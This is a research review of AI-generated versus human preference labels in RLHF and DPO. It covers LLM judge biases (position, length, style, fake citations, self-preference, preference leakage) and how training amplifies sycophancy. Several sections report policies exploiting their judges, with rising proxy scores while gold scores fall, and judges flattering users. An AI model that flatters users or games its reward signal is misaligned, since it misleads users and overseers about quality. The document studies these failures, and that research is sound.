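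The human figure of 77% therefore applies to pairs that the filters selected as unusually clear. Anthropic, which employs two of the three researchers, explains in a post on the benchmark that human judgment is the only standard for the hardest tasks, so the team looked for cases on which people agree.

Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models tested, at 60%, narrowly above the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs (roughly 40% to 60%). The other models all fell within that range. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the rubric told raters not to focus on. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt.

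A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 had no web search.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that, once a shortcut is removed, scores on the benchmark have declined over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which now score below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. A score clearly below chance would fit that explanation, since a judge with no relevant opinion should get about half the pairs right. With so few pairs, though, only a score below about 40% is unlikely to be due to chance.

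*TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgment by experimental results instead of agreement with experts. At least two experts attempted each task with the same computing budget and the same AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the human baseline. An AI system can therefore disagree with the experts and still beat them. *TASTE* counts every disagreement with its labels as an error, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's judgment is worse. Low agreement is still a problem for a developer who wants labels that represent the experts' preferences.

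### How reliable human labels are

Human labels are an imperfect standard. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. They also point out that a preference pair usually has no true label, because people can legitimately want different things. Some of what researchers count as noise may be real disagreement.

Their model of a human annotator shows why the two are hard to separate. With probability η, the annotator reads the pair carefully and chooses as a random member of the population would, picking response y₁ with probability p. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. The chance of choosing y₁ is then

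η · p + (1 − η)/2

If 80% of people prefer y₁, and annotators judge carefully 70% of the time and pick at random otherwise, they choose y₁ 71% of the time, and two of them agree on 59% of such pairs. Perfectly careful annotators would produce the same figures if 71% of people preferred y₁, so a company can't tell from agreement alone whether its annotators are careless or the question is divisive.

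Checking annotators against an expert has the same weakness, since the expert is also one person with preferences. On pairs where people split 80 to 20, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who labels at random agrees 50% of the time. With about 30 checked labels, that gap is twice the standard error. If people split 60 to 40, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, and the same test takes about 2,500 labels. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, and show when this works better than expert checks. Self-consistency checks are suited to detecting human carelessness, but a reward model that always gives a response the same score would pass perfectly, whatever its errors.

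The discussions recorded for *TASTE* offer rare evidence of why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues attribute 32% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which more care or knowledge might fix. They attribute another 44%, which closer attention would not settle, to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or to different weightings of importance, novelty and feasibility.

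People can also make systematic errors. Peng and colleagues built their reward models from users' reactions in real chatbot conversations, and found that users often objected when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. An LLM identified and corrected about 572 of these reactions, or 0.3% of a dataset of 186,000. On test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller reward model scored the refusal higher 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% of the time with them. However, the corrections also lowered its accuracy on ordinary requests that deserved an answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

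### Policies trained on human and AI labels

A more direct test is to train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which they prefer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* ran this test using the same response pairs for both policies, so only the source of the labels differed. PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels, and the policies were much smaller PaLM 2 models. Both policies learned through reinforcement learning from a reward model, and human raters compared their outputs with the starting policy's.

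| Measure (human raters) | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting policy, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the starting policy, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The two policies were about equal on summaries and helpfulness, and each won 50% of direct comparisons between their summaries. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness. Raters judged 64% of the starting policy's responses harmless.

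A smaller policy might gain some of a stronger model's ability by training on its labels. To test this on summaries, the team used a model the same size as the policy as the labeler. Its labels matched human labels 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the large model's, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 68% of the time.

*AlpacaFarm* compared training methods instead of individual policies. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on simulated labels and ranked the methods with a simulated evaluator, then repeated the work with human labels and human evaluators. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, although the simulated annotators matched people on only 65% of pairs. The team had flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels to imitate the variation among people. This is good evidence that AI labels can identify the better training method, but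 it doesn't show that they produce as good a policy as human labels do.

There is less evidence of this kind for direct alignment. The DPO comparisons in the statistical rejection sampling study and in Banerjee and colleagues' work changed both the annotator and the responses.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

Agreement with "people" means agreement with the particular raters, who were graduate students for MT-Bench and ten researchers from two organizations for *TASTE*. An annotator can also agree with a group as often as possible and still ignore a large minority. Suppose 70% of users want short answers and 30% want long ones. An annotator that always chooses the short answer matches a random user 70% of the time, while two random users match each other only 58% of the time. No annotator can do better without knowing which user it is labeling for, but its labels never reflect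 the preference of the other 30%.

LLM judges also tend to agree with one another more than people do. This may be because they track human preferences with less noise than an individual rater does. That fits *Distill, Debate, Discover*, where the two judges agreed 82% of the time and each matched people more often than people matched each other. The judges may instead share preferences of their own. That fits the subjective rubrics in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where judges agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, reaches this second conclusion for legal reasoning. Its three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than its three human annotators did, but in a pattern that the humans did not share. Adding more judges of this kind to a panel would make the labels more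 stable but not more representative.

Including reactions from more people seems to help. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets of equal size, one with reactions from ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on data from more users were consistently more accurate on RM-Bench. However, that benchmark has fixed correct choices, so it doesn't measure how well the models represented users' differing preferences.

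## Systematic errors in AI labels

Researchers usually find an annotator's systematic errors by changing one thing and repeating the judgment. They swap the order of two responses, make one of them longer, or show the same response to a different judge. If the judgment changes but the quality hasn't, the label depends on something other than quality, and a policy trained on such labels will learn to produce it.

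### Position

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare pairs of responses to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and the Gemma 2 judge did so on 78.8%. Indecision alone can't explain these rates, because a judge that picks response y₁ with probability p in either order contradicts itself at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

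The four families date from 2024, and newer judges probably do better. GLM-5.3-Flash, the judge in Qian's study of Chinese essays, gave contradictory verdicts on 20% of pairs. Position also matters more when a judge compares several responses at once. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges with three or four answers in a single prompt, and most changed their verdict more than half the time when the order changed.

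The effect of position bias on a dataset depends on how the developer orders the responses. If the order is random, position is unrelated to the text, so the wrong labels are random errors. If the template always puts the policy's newest response first, a judge that favors the first position will consistently favor new responses, and the error becomes systematic. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent labels prevents this, but it would have left Awuni and colleagues with only 44.6% of their pairs. It also discards any real preference the judge had on the other pairs.

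### Length

Length bias is still large in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for the question, the judge, the answering model and the order, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because a longer clinical answer may cover more, and completeness was one of the judges' five criteria.

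A cleaner test changes the length and keeps the content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be wordier, then rewrite the wordy versions to be plain again. Comparing the two rewrites removes the effect of rewriting itself. The models they tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, however, some judges became less likely to choose answers that were made longer but not better.

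A limit on the length ratio within a pair, like the one in LLM-jp-4, only partly addresses length bias, because the annotator can still favor the longer response in the pairs that remain.

### Style over substance

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked LLM judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall score. Across the evaluated models, the style rating correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This alone is weak evidence that style drove the overall scores, because the judges gave all the ratings together, and a good overall impression may have raised the style rating.

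In a second, more convincing experiment, the team changed one aspect of every response from their best-scoring model and measured how much its benchmark score fell.

| Change to the responses | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that may have missed many of the false facts. A stronger judge would probably penalize them more.

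A preference for a style is an error only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people often did too, so the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

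All four reward models were trained on the same public set of preference pairs, and a sample of it had mild imbalances. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these imbalances. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. A developer who labels new pairs with such a model passes the exaggerated preferences on to the next policy.

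The bias shrank when the reward models were also trained on pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard reward model benchmark. Disagreement fell most on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points on length. It rose by about four points each on lists and flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued these before and now undervalued them.

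### Fake citations

A made-up citation can also change a judge's verdict. Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers from public DPO datasets, added a made-up citation to one answer in each pair, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the answers are unchanged, so the table also gives the result of a plain rerun on the larger set of pairs from the same datasets.

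| Judge | Same verdict, plain rerun | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did. The judge models are all about two years old, and they differ so much that the results are a poor guide to any current model.

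A judge with authority bias would label some responses as chosen because they cite sources that don't exist, and DPO training on those labels would make such citations more likely. A partial remedy is to have a model screen each case for bias before judging it. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 each recognized the authority cue in 84% of cases. Looking up the sources would be more reliable, but the judge would need a search tool.

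### Does a judge prefer its own text because it is better?

The crudest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answers, but the judge may be right to prefer them. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' responses. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses, so it made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look neutral.

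They then kept the responses the same and changed the judge. Each family's responses received more support from the related judge than from the other three. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaged 6.7. Qwen and Yi now had the same advantage of 7.6 points.

Ansari and colleagues used the same approach with current models, comparing a judge's ranking of its own answers with the other seven judges' rankings of them. The table shows their results converted to average ranks, from 1 (best) to 8.

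| Model | Place given by itself | Place given by the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, and the other judges largely agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers nearly as high, but the other judges put them in the middle. Even the Qwen models, which ranked their own answers near the bottom, placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

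The objection could still hold if each model detected merits in its own answers that the other seven missed. Ansari and colleagues can't rule this out, because their physicians' review is unfinished. Awuni and colleagues had verdicts from two people, who agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the effect.

Tasks that a program can check give stronger evidence about self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer programs passed certain tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failing program as passing when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so the ratio probably reflects very few mistakes about other models' programs. On a second benchmark, which checks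 simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the bias was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges.

Some of this may come from a shared blind spot rather than favoritism. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when judging the result, and so give the faulty program the better label, just as favoritism would.

Some judges undervalue their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired each model's answers with others that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost the same. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43% for similar pairs by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against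 a baseline of 42%. *UDA* (2025) reports a similar spread on another benchmark, from −38% to +90%.

Pombal and colleagues nevertheless found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own programs, so a model can apparently rate its own style poorly and still miss its own mistakes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes measuring self-preference against trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers, which also separates bias from quality.

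### Where self-preference comes from and what reduces it

Judges can favor an answer without knowing which model wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Familiarity is a more likely cause. Awuni and colleagues found that, under the judge model, the typical token was about twice as probable in a related model's response as in an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the family effect in their statistical model, although it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

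Self-preference matters most for datasets that mix responses from many models, because responses from models related to the annotator win too often. If one policy wrote both responses, a fixed bonus for that policy's text cancels out, as does any error shared by every response to a prompt. The annotator may still favor whichever response is closer to its own style. That could affect a project like LLM-jp-4, where the judge also generated most of the policy's fine-tuning data.

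Several changes to the judging procedure help, but none removes the bias:

- A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference in tests by Pombal and colleagues, with equal or better accuracy. They also found much less bias in separate ratings than in direct comparisons.
- Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average, so about two-thirds remained.
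- Using a rubric made almost no difference in the medical study. The bias was 1.22 places with one and 1.26 without.

Using an annotator from an unrelated model family avoids the family bonus but not the biases that most judges share. In the style study, the link between style and overall score was equally strong for three OpenAI judges and one from Anthropic.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a policy whose training data came from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

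In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each teacher's answers. The students started from models without instruction tuning, to avoid traces of other teachers. The teachers then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

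A student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. The final score is the mean of the two students' scores. If two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student's average win rate is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar for a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. The team then varied how the judge, GPT-4o or Gemini, was related to the source of the training data.

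| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

These students learned by copying whole answers. To test the effect of labels alone, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a student on human-written data, sampled two of its responses per prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini label the pairs, and trained with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%. If the two policies are equally good, each annotator gives its own policy about 52.6% of the wins. The effect is small, but it could decide a close comparison between training methods when one model both labels the pairs and grades the results, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr.

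The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their students' writing, but a small classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognizable habits. Rewriting their responses to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits lowered it almost as much. Correcting for length is not enough, since the original score was still 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which is designed to limit the effect of length.

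Li and colleagues also tested remedies on human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored the student than it wrongly favored the opponent. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6, and paraphrasing the responses raised it slightly, although rewriting had helped in the earlier test.

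Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (March 2026) that preference labels can even pass on traits unrelated to the visible content of the responses.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and compared neutral answers with flattering ones. People chose the flattering answer about half the time. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

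Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (February 2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such a preference grows during training. Suppose a user writes, "I think the sky is blue because it reflects the sea." Some of the policy's responses will agree, and others will correct the mistake. A mixed pair contains one of each. If P is the probability that the annotator prefers the agreeing response, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

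B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model. When the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, log(P / (1 − P)) is the gap in reward between the two responses. B is therefore the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Pairs in which both responses agree, or both correct, don't affect it.

The effect on the policy follows from the ideal solution, in which each response is reweighted by exp(r/β). Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over correcting ones. Then

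odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, this is the same as B being positive. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the coefficient here.)

In two made-up cases, the reference model agrees with the user 30% of the time. In the first, the annotator prefers the agreeing response in 55% of mixed pairs, whichever responses they contain, so B = log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. In the second, every correcting response has a reward of 0, nine-tenths of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.3, and the other tenth are unusually persuasive, with a reward of 0.5. B is then −0.22, and the annotator prefers the agreeing response in only 45% of mixed pairs.

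| Case | B | Agreement before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference for agreement | 0.20 | 30% | 34% | 76% |
| Agreement usually loses, with a few persuasive exceptions | −0.22 | 30% | 26% | 86% |

In the first case, a preference barely visible in the labels more than doubles the rate of agreement at β = 0.1, because dividing the reward gap by β makes it ten times larger. In the second case, B correctly predicts that agreement falls with light training, but with stronger training the few persuasive responses dominate m₁ and agreement rises sharply.

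The effect also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the mistake. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the slight preference in the first case would raise this to 7%. If it never agreed, the rate would stay at zero.

If the labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a positive B guarantees a higher average reward for agreement only when it is large enough to outweigh the model's errors. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the fitted model is off by 0.02 on average, B must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, so the first case would narrowly miss the guarantee. The result also doesn't cover labels in which the higher score always wins, because P is then 0 or 1 and the logarithm is infinite.

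Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The team didn't test DPO, although DPO's ideal policy has the same form.

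Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative. In the first case, it is 0.2, which keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, even when the agreement is implicit. They did not train a policy with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

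They trace the problem to human raters and see it as a reason to consider feedback from models or explicit rules. The flattery results suggest caution, because the LLM judges preferred flattering answers more often than people did. In *Alignment Tampering* (May 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found that even an annotator with no preference for a bias can amplify it if the biased responses are also better.

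## Why a more accurate annotator may not train a better policy

Developers usually choose an annotator by its accuracy on a fixed set of labeled pairs. In training, the annotator labels the policy's own responses, which change as the policy learns if training is online. An annotator that is accurate on the test set can therefore be inaccurate on the pairs used to train the policy.

Suppose two judges label answers to the blue-sky prompt. Judge X is very good at spotting false answers but tends to prefer padded ones. Judge Y is a little worse on facts and better on padding. In the test set, 80% of the pairs set a true answer against a false one. After some training, the policy rarely claims that the sky reflects the sea, and 80% of its pairs differ only in padding. With made-up accuracies, the ranking of the judges reverses:

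| Pairs | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| True answer against false answer | 95% | 85% |
| Concise answer against padded answer | 40% | 70% |
| Test set | 84% | 82% |
| Policy's later answers | 51% | 73% |

### PPE: nine reward models, one DPO recipe

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (September 2024), Frick, Li and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy with how much people liked the policies trained on their labels. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models score them all. For each reward model, they marked the highest-scoring response to a prompt as chosen and one at a randomly drawn rank as rejected, using the same ranks for all nine. They then used offline DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots.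 The policies and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes.

The table compares each policy's rating with its reward model's accuracy on PPE, the benchmark the paper introduces. Accuracy is the share of 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes that the reward model matched, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
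| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the model they started from, although the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The policy trained on the largest reward model's labels rated lowest.

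Accuracy on human votes was still the best predictor Frick and colleagues found, and they report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' ratings. The two columns above correlate at about 0.7, but at only about 0.3 without the two Athene models. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings slightly better than its overall accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the annotator is weak.

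One reason is that accuracy on these votes is a crude measure. A rule that always picks the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. The test responses also came from 20 chatbots, while the reward models labeled pairs from a single chatbot.

### RewardBench 2: different scores, similar policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. Guessing would score 25%. They then tested how well the benchmark's scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses.

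The first was best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, which the team ran with 17 reward models. The starting policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before preference training, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the results by how closely the reward model matched the policy.

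| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, yet their policies all scored about 60. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Very low accuracy did hurt the policy, so the benchmark can at least identify reward models to avoid.

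A reward model matched the policy if it came from the same line of fine-tuned models and its training data included the kinds of prompts used in PPO. The three reward models in the last row came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but their policies barely improved on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 have the same base model, so sharing a base model was not enough. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

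The similar scores among matched reward models may partly reflect a limit on how much the model could learn from the preference data. A Tulu 3 policy trained with DPO on the same data scored 60.3, so that limit may be about 60. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide some differences in how reliably the reward models worked.

These results come from PPO and may not carry over to DPO. In offline DPO, the reward model ranks a batch of the starting policy's responses only once, which is closer to best-of-16 sampling. Benchmark accuracy might therefore be a better guide for offline labeling than the PPO results suggest, although PPE tested offline DPO and found that benchmark accuracy was only loosely related to the results.

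### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges in online DPO

The most direct evidence on DPO comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026). It trained policies to write short stories, using LLM judges to label the pairs. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and each has one of three roles.

The gold evaluator stands in for human judgment. It is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

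The proxy judges are smaller models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) trained to reproduce the gold evaluator's labels on other pairs of Reddit stories. "Thinking" judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges give the verdict immediately. A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of 1,000 pairs.

The policy, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned from a proxy judge through online DPO. At each step, it wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared the two in both orders, and the training program dropped the pair if the verdicts canceled out. It used the remaining pairs to compute the DPO loss, with β = 0.02. Every 10 steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared these stories to determine the policy's Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance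 of winning a comparison.

Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. Answer-only judges nevertheless trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
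| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The interval excludes zero in five settings. However, the intervals account only for chance in the comparisons, not for variation between training runs, since the team trained only one policy per judge in each setting.

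Even among thinking judges, the most accurate one did not train the best policy. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter judge every 50 steps during its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. In this run, the version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final version did.

Large differences in accuracy did matter. Training the 4-billion-parameter thinking model as a judge in the main recipe raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2% and its policy's peak rating by about 260 points. Training the answer-only judge of the same size raised its policy's peak rating by about 485 points.

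### Larger judges

Increasing the judge's size usually led to a better policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The table shows the average of the five highest ratings in each run for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge size | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

Across all settings with answer-only judges, doubling judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, compared with about 176 for doubling policy size. For thinking judges, both gains were a little under 120 points. Raychev and colleagues present these figures as summaries of 16 runs, not as predictions.

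The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse (1645 against 1513). With thinking judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better (1488 against 1402). This comparison doesn't account for the compute needed to run the models, and a thinking judge generates far more text.

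### What the gold ratings leave open

The ratings show how well the policies satisfied the gold evaluator, which learned from votes on human-written stories and may be less reliable on stories by a heavily trained model. In one setting, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy at its peak began with the same line. A person reading a dozen of these stories would notice the repetition immediately, but the gold evaluator cannot penalize it because it compares only two stories at a time.

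The gold evaluator is also an answer-only model from the same family as the proxies. Answer-only judges may share some of its quirks, which would raise their policies' ratings without making the stories better. As a check, the team had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, 17 of the 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. This is too close to an even split to confirm or refute the gold evaluator's ranking. The larger model was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so even clear agreement would have given the ranking only limited support.

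The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the thinking judges with reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the difference. The main experiments cover only creative writing, where no program can check which response is right.

An earlier study with a similar design reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., March 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, and then used those judges to train policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were almost equally accurate on a fixed test set, but the policies they trained differed. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges received rising scores from their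 own judge while their scores from the gold evaluator fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold evaluator.

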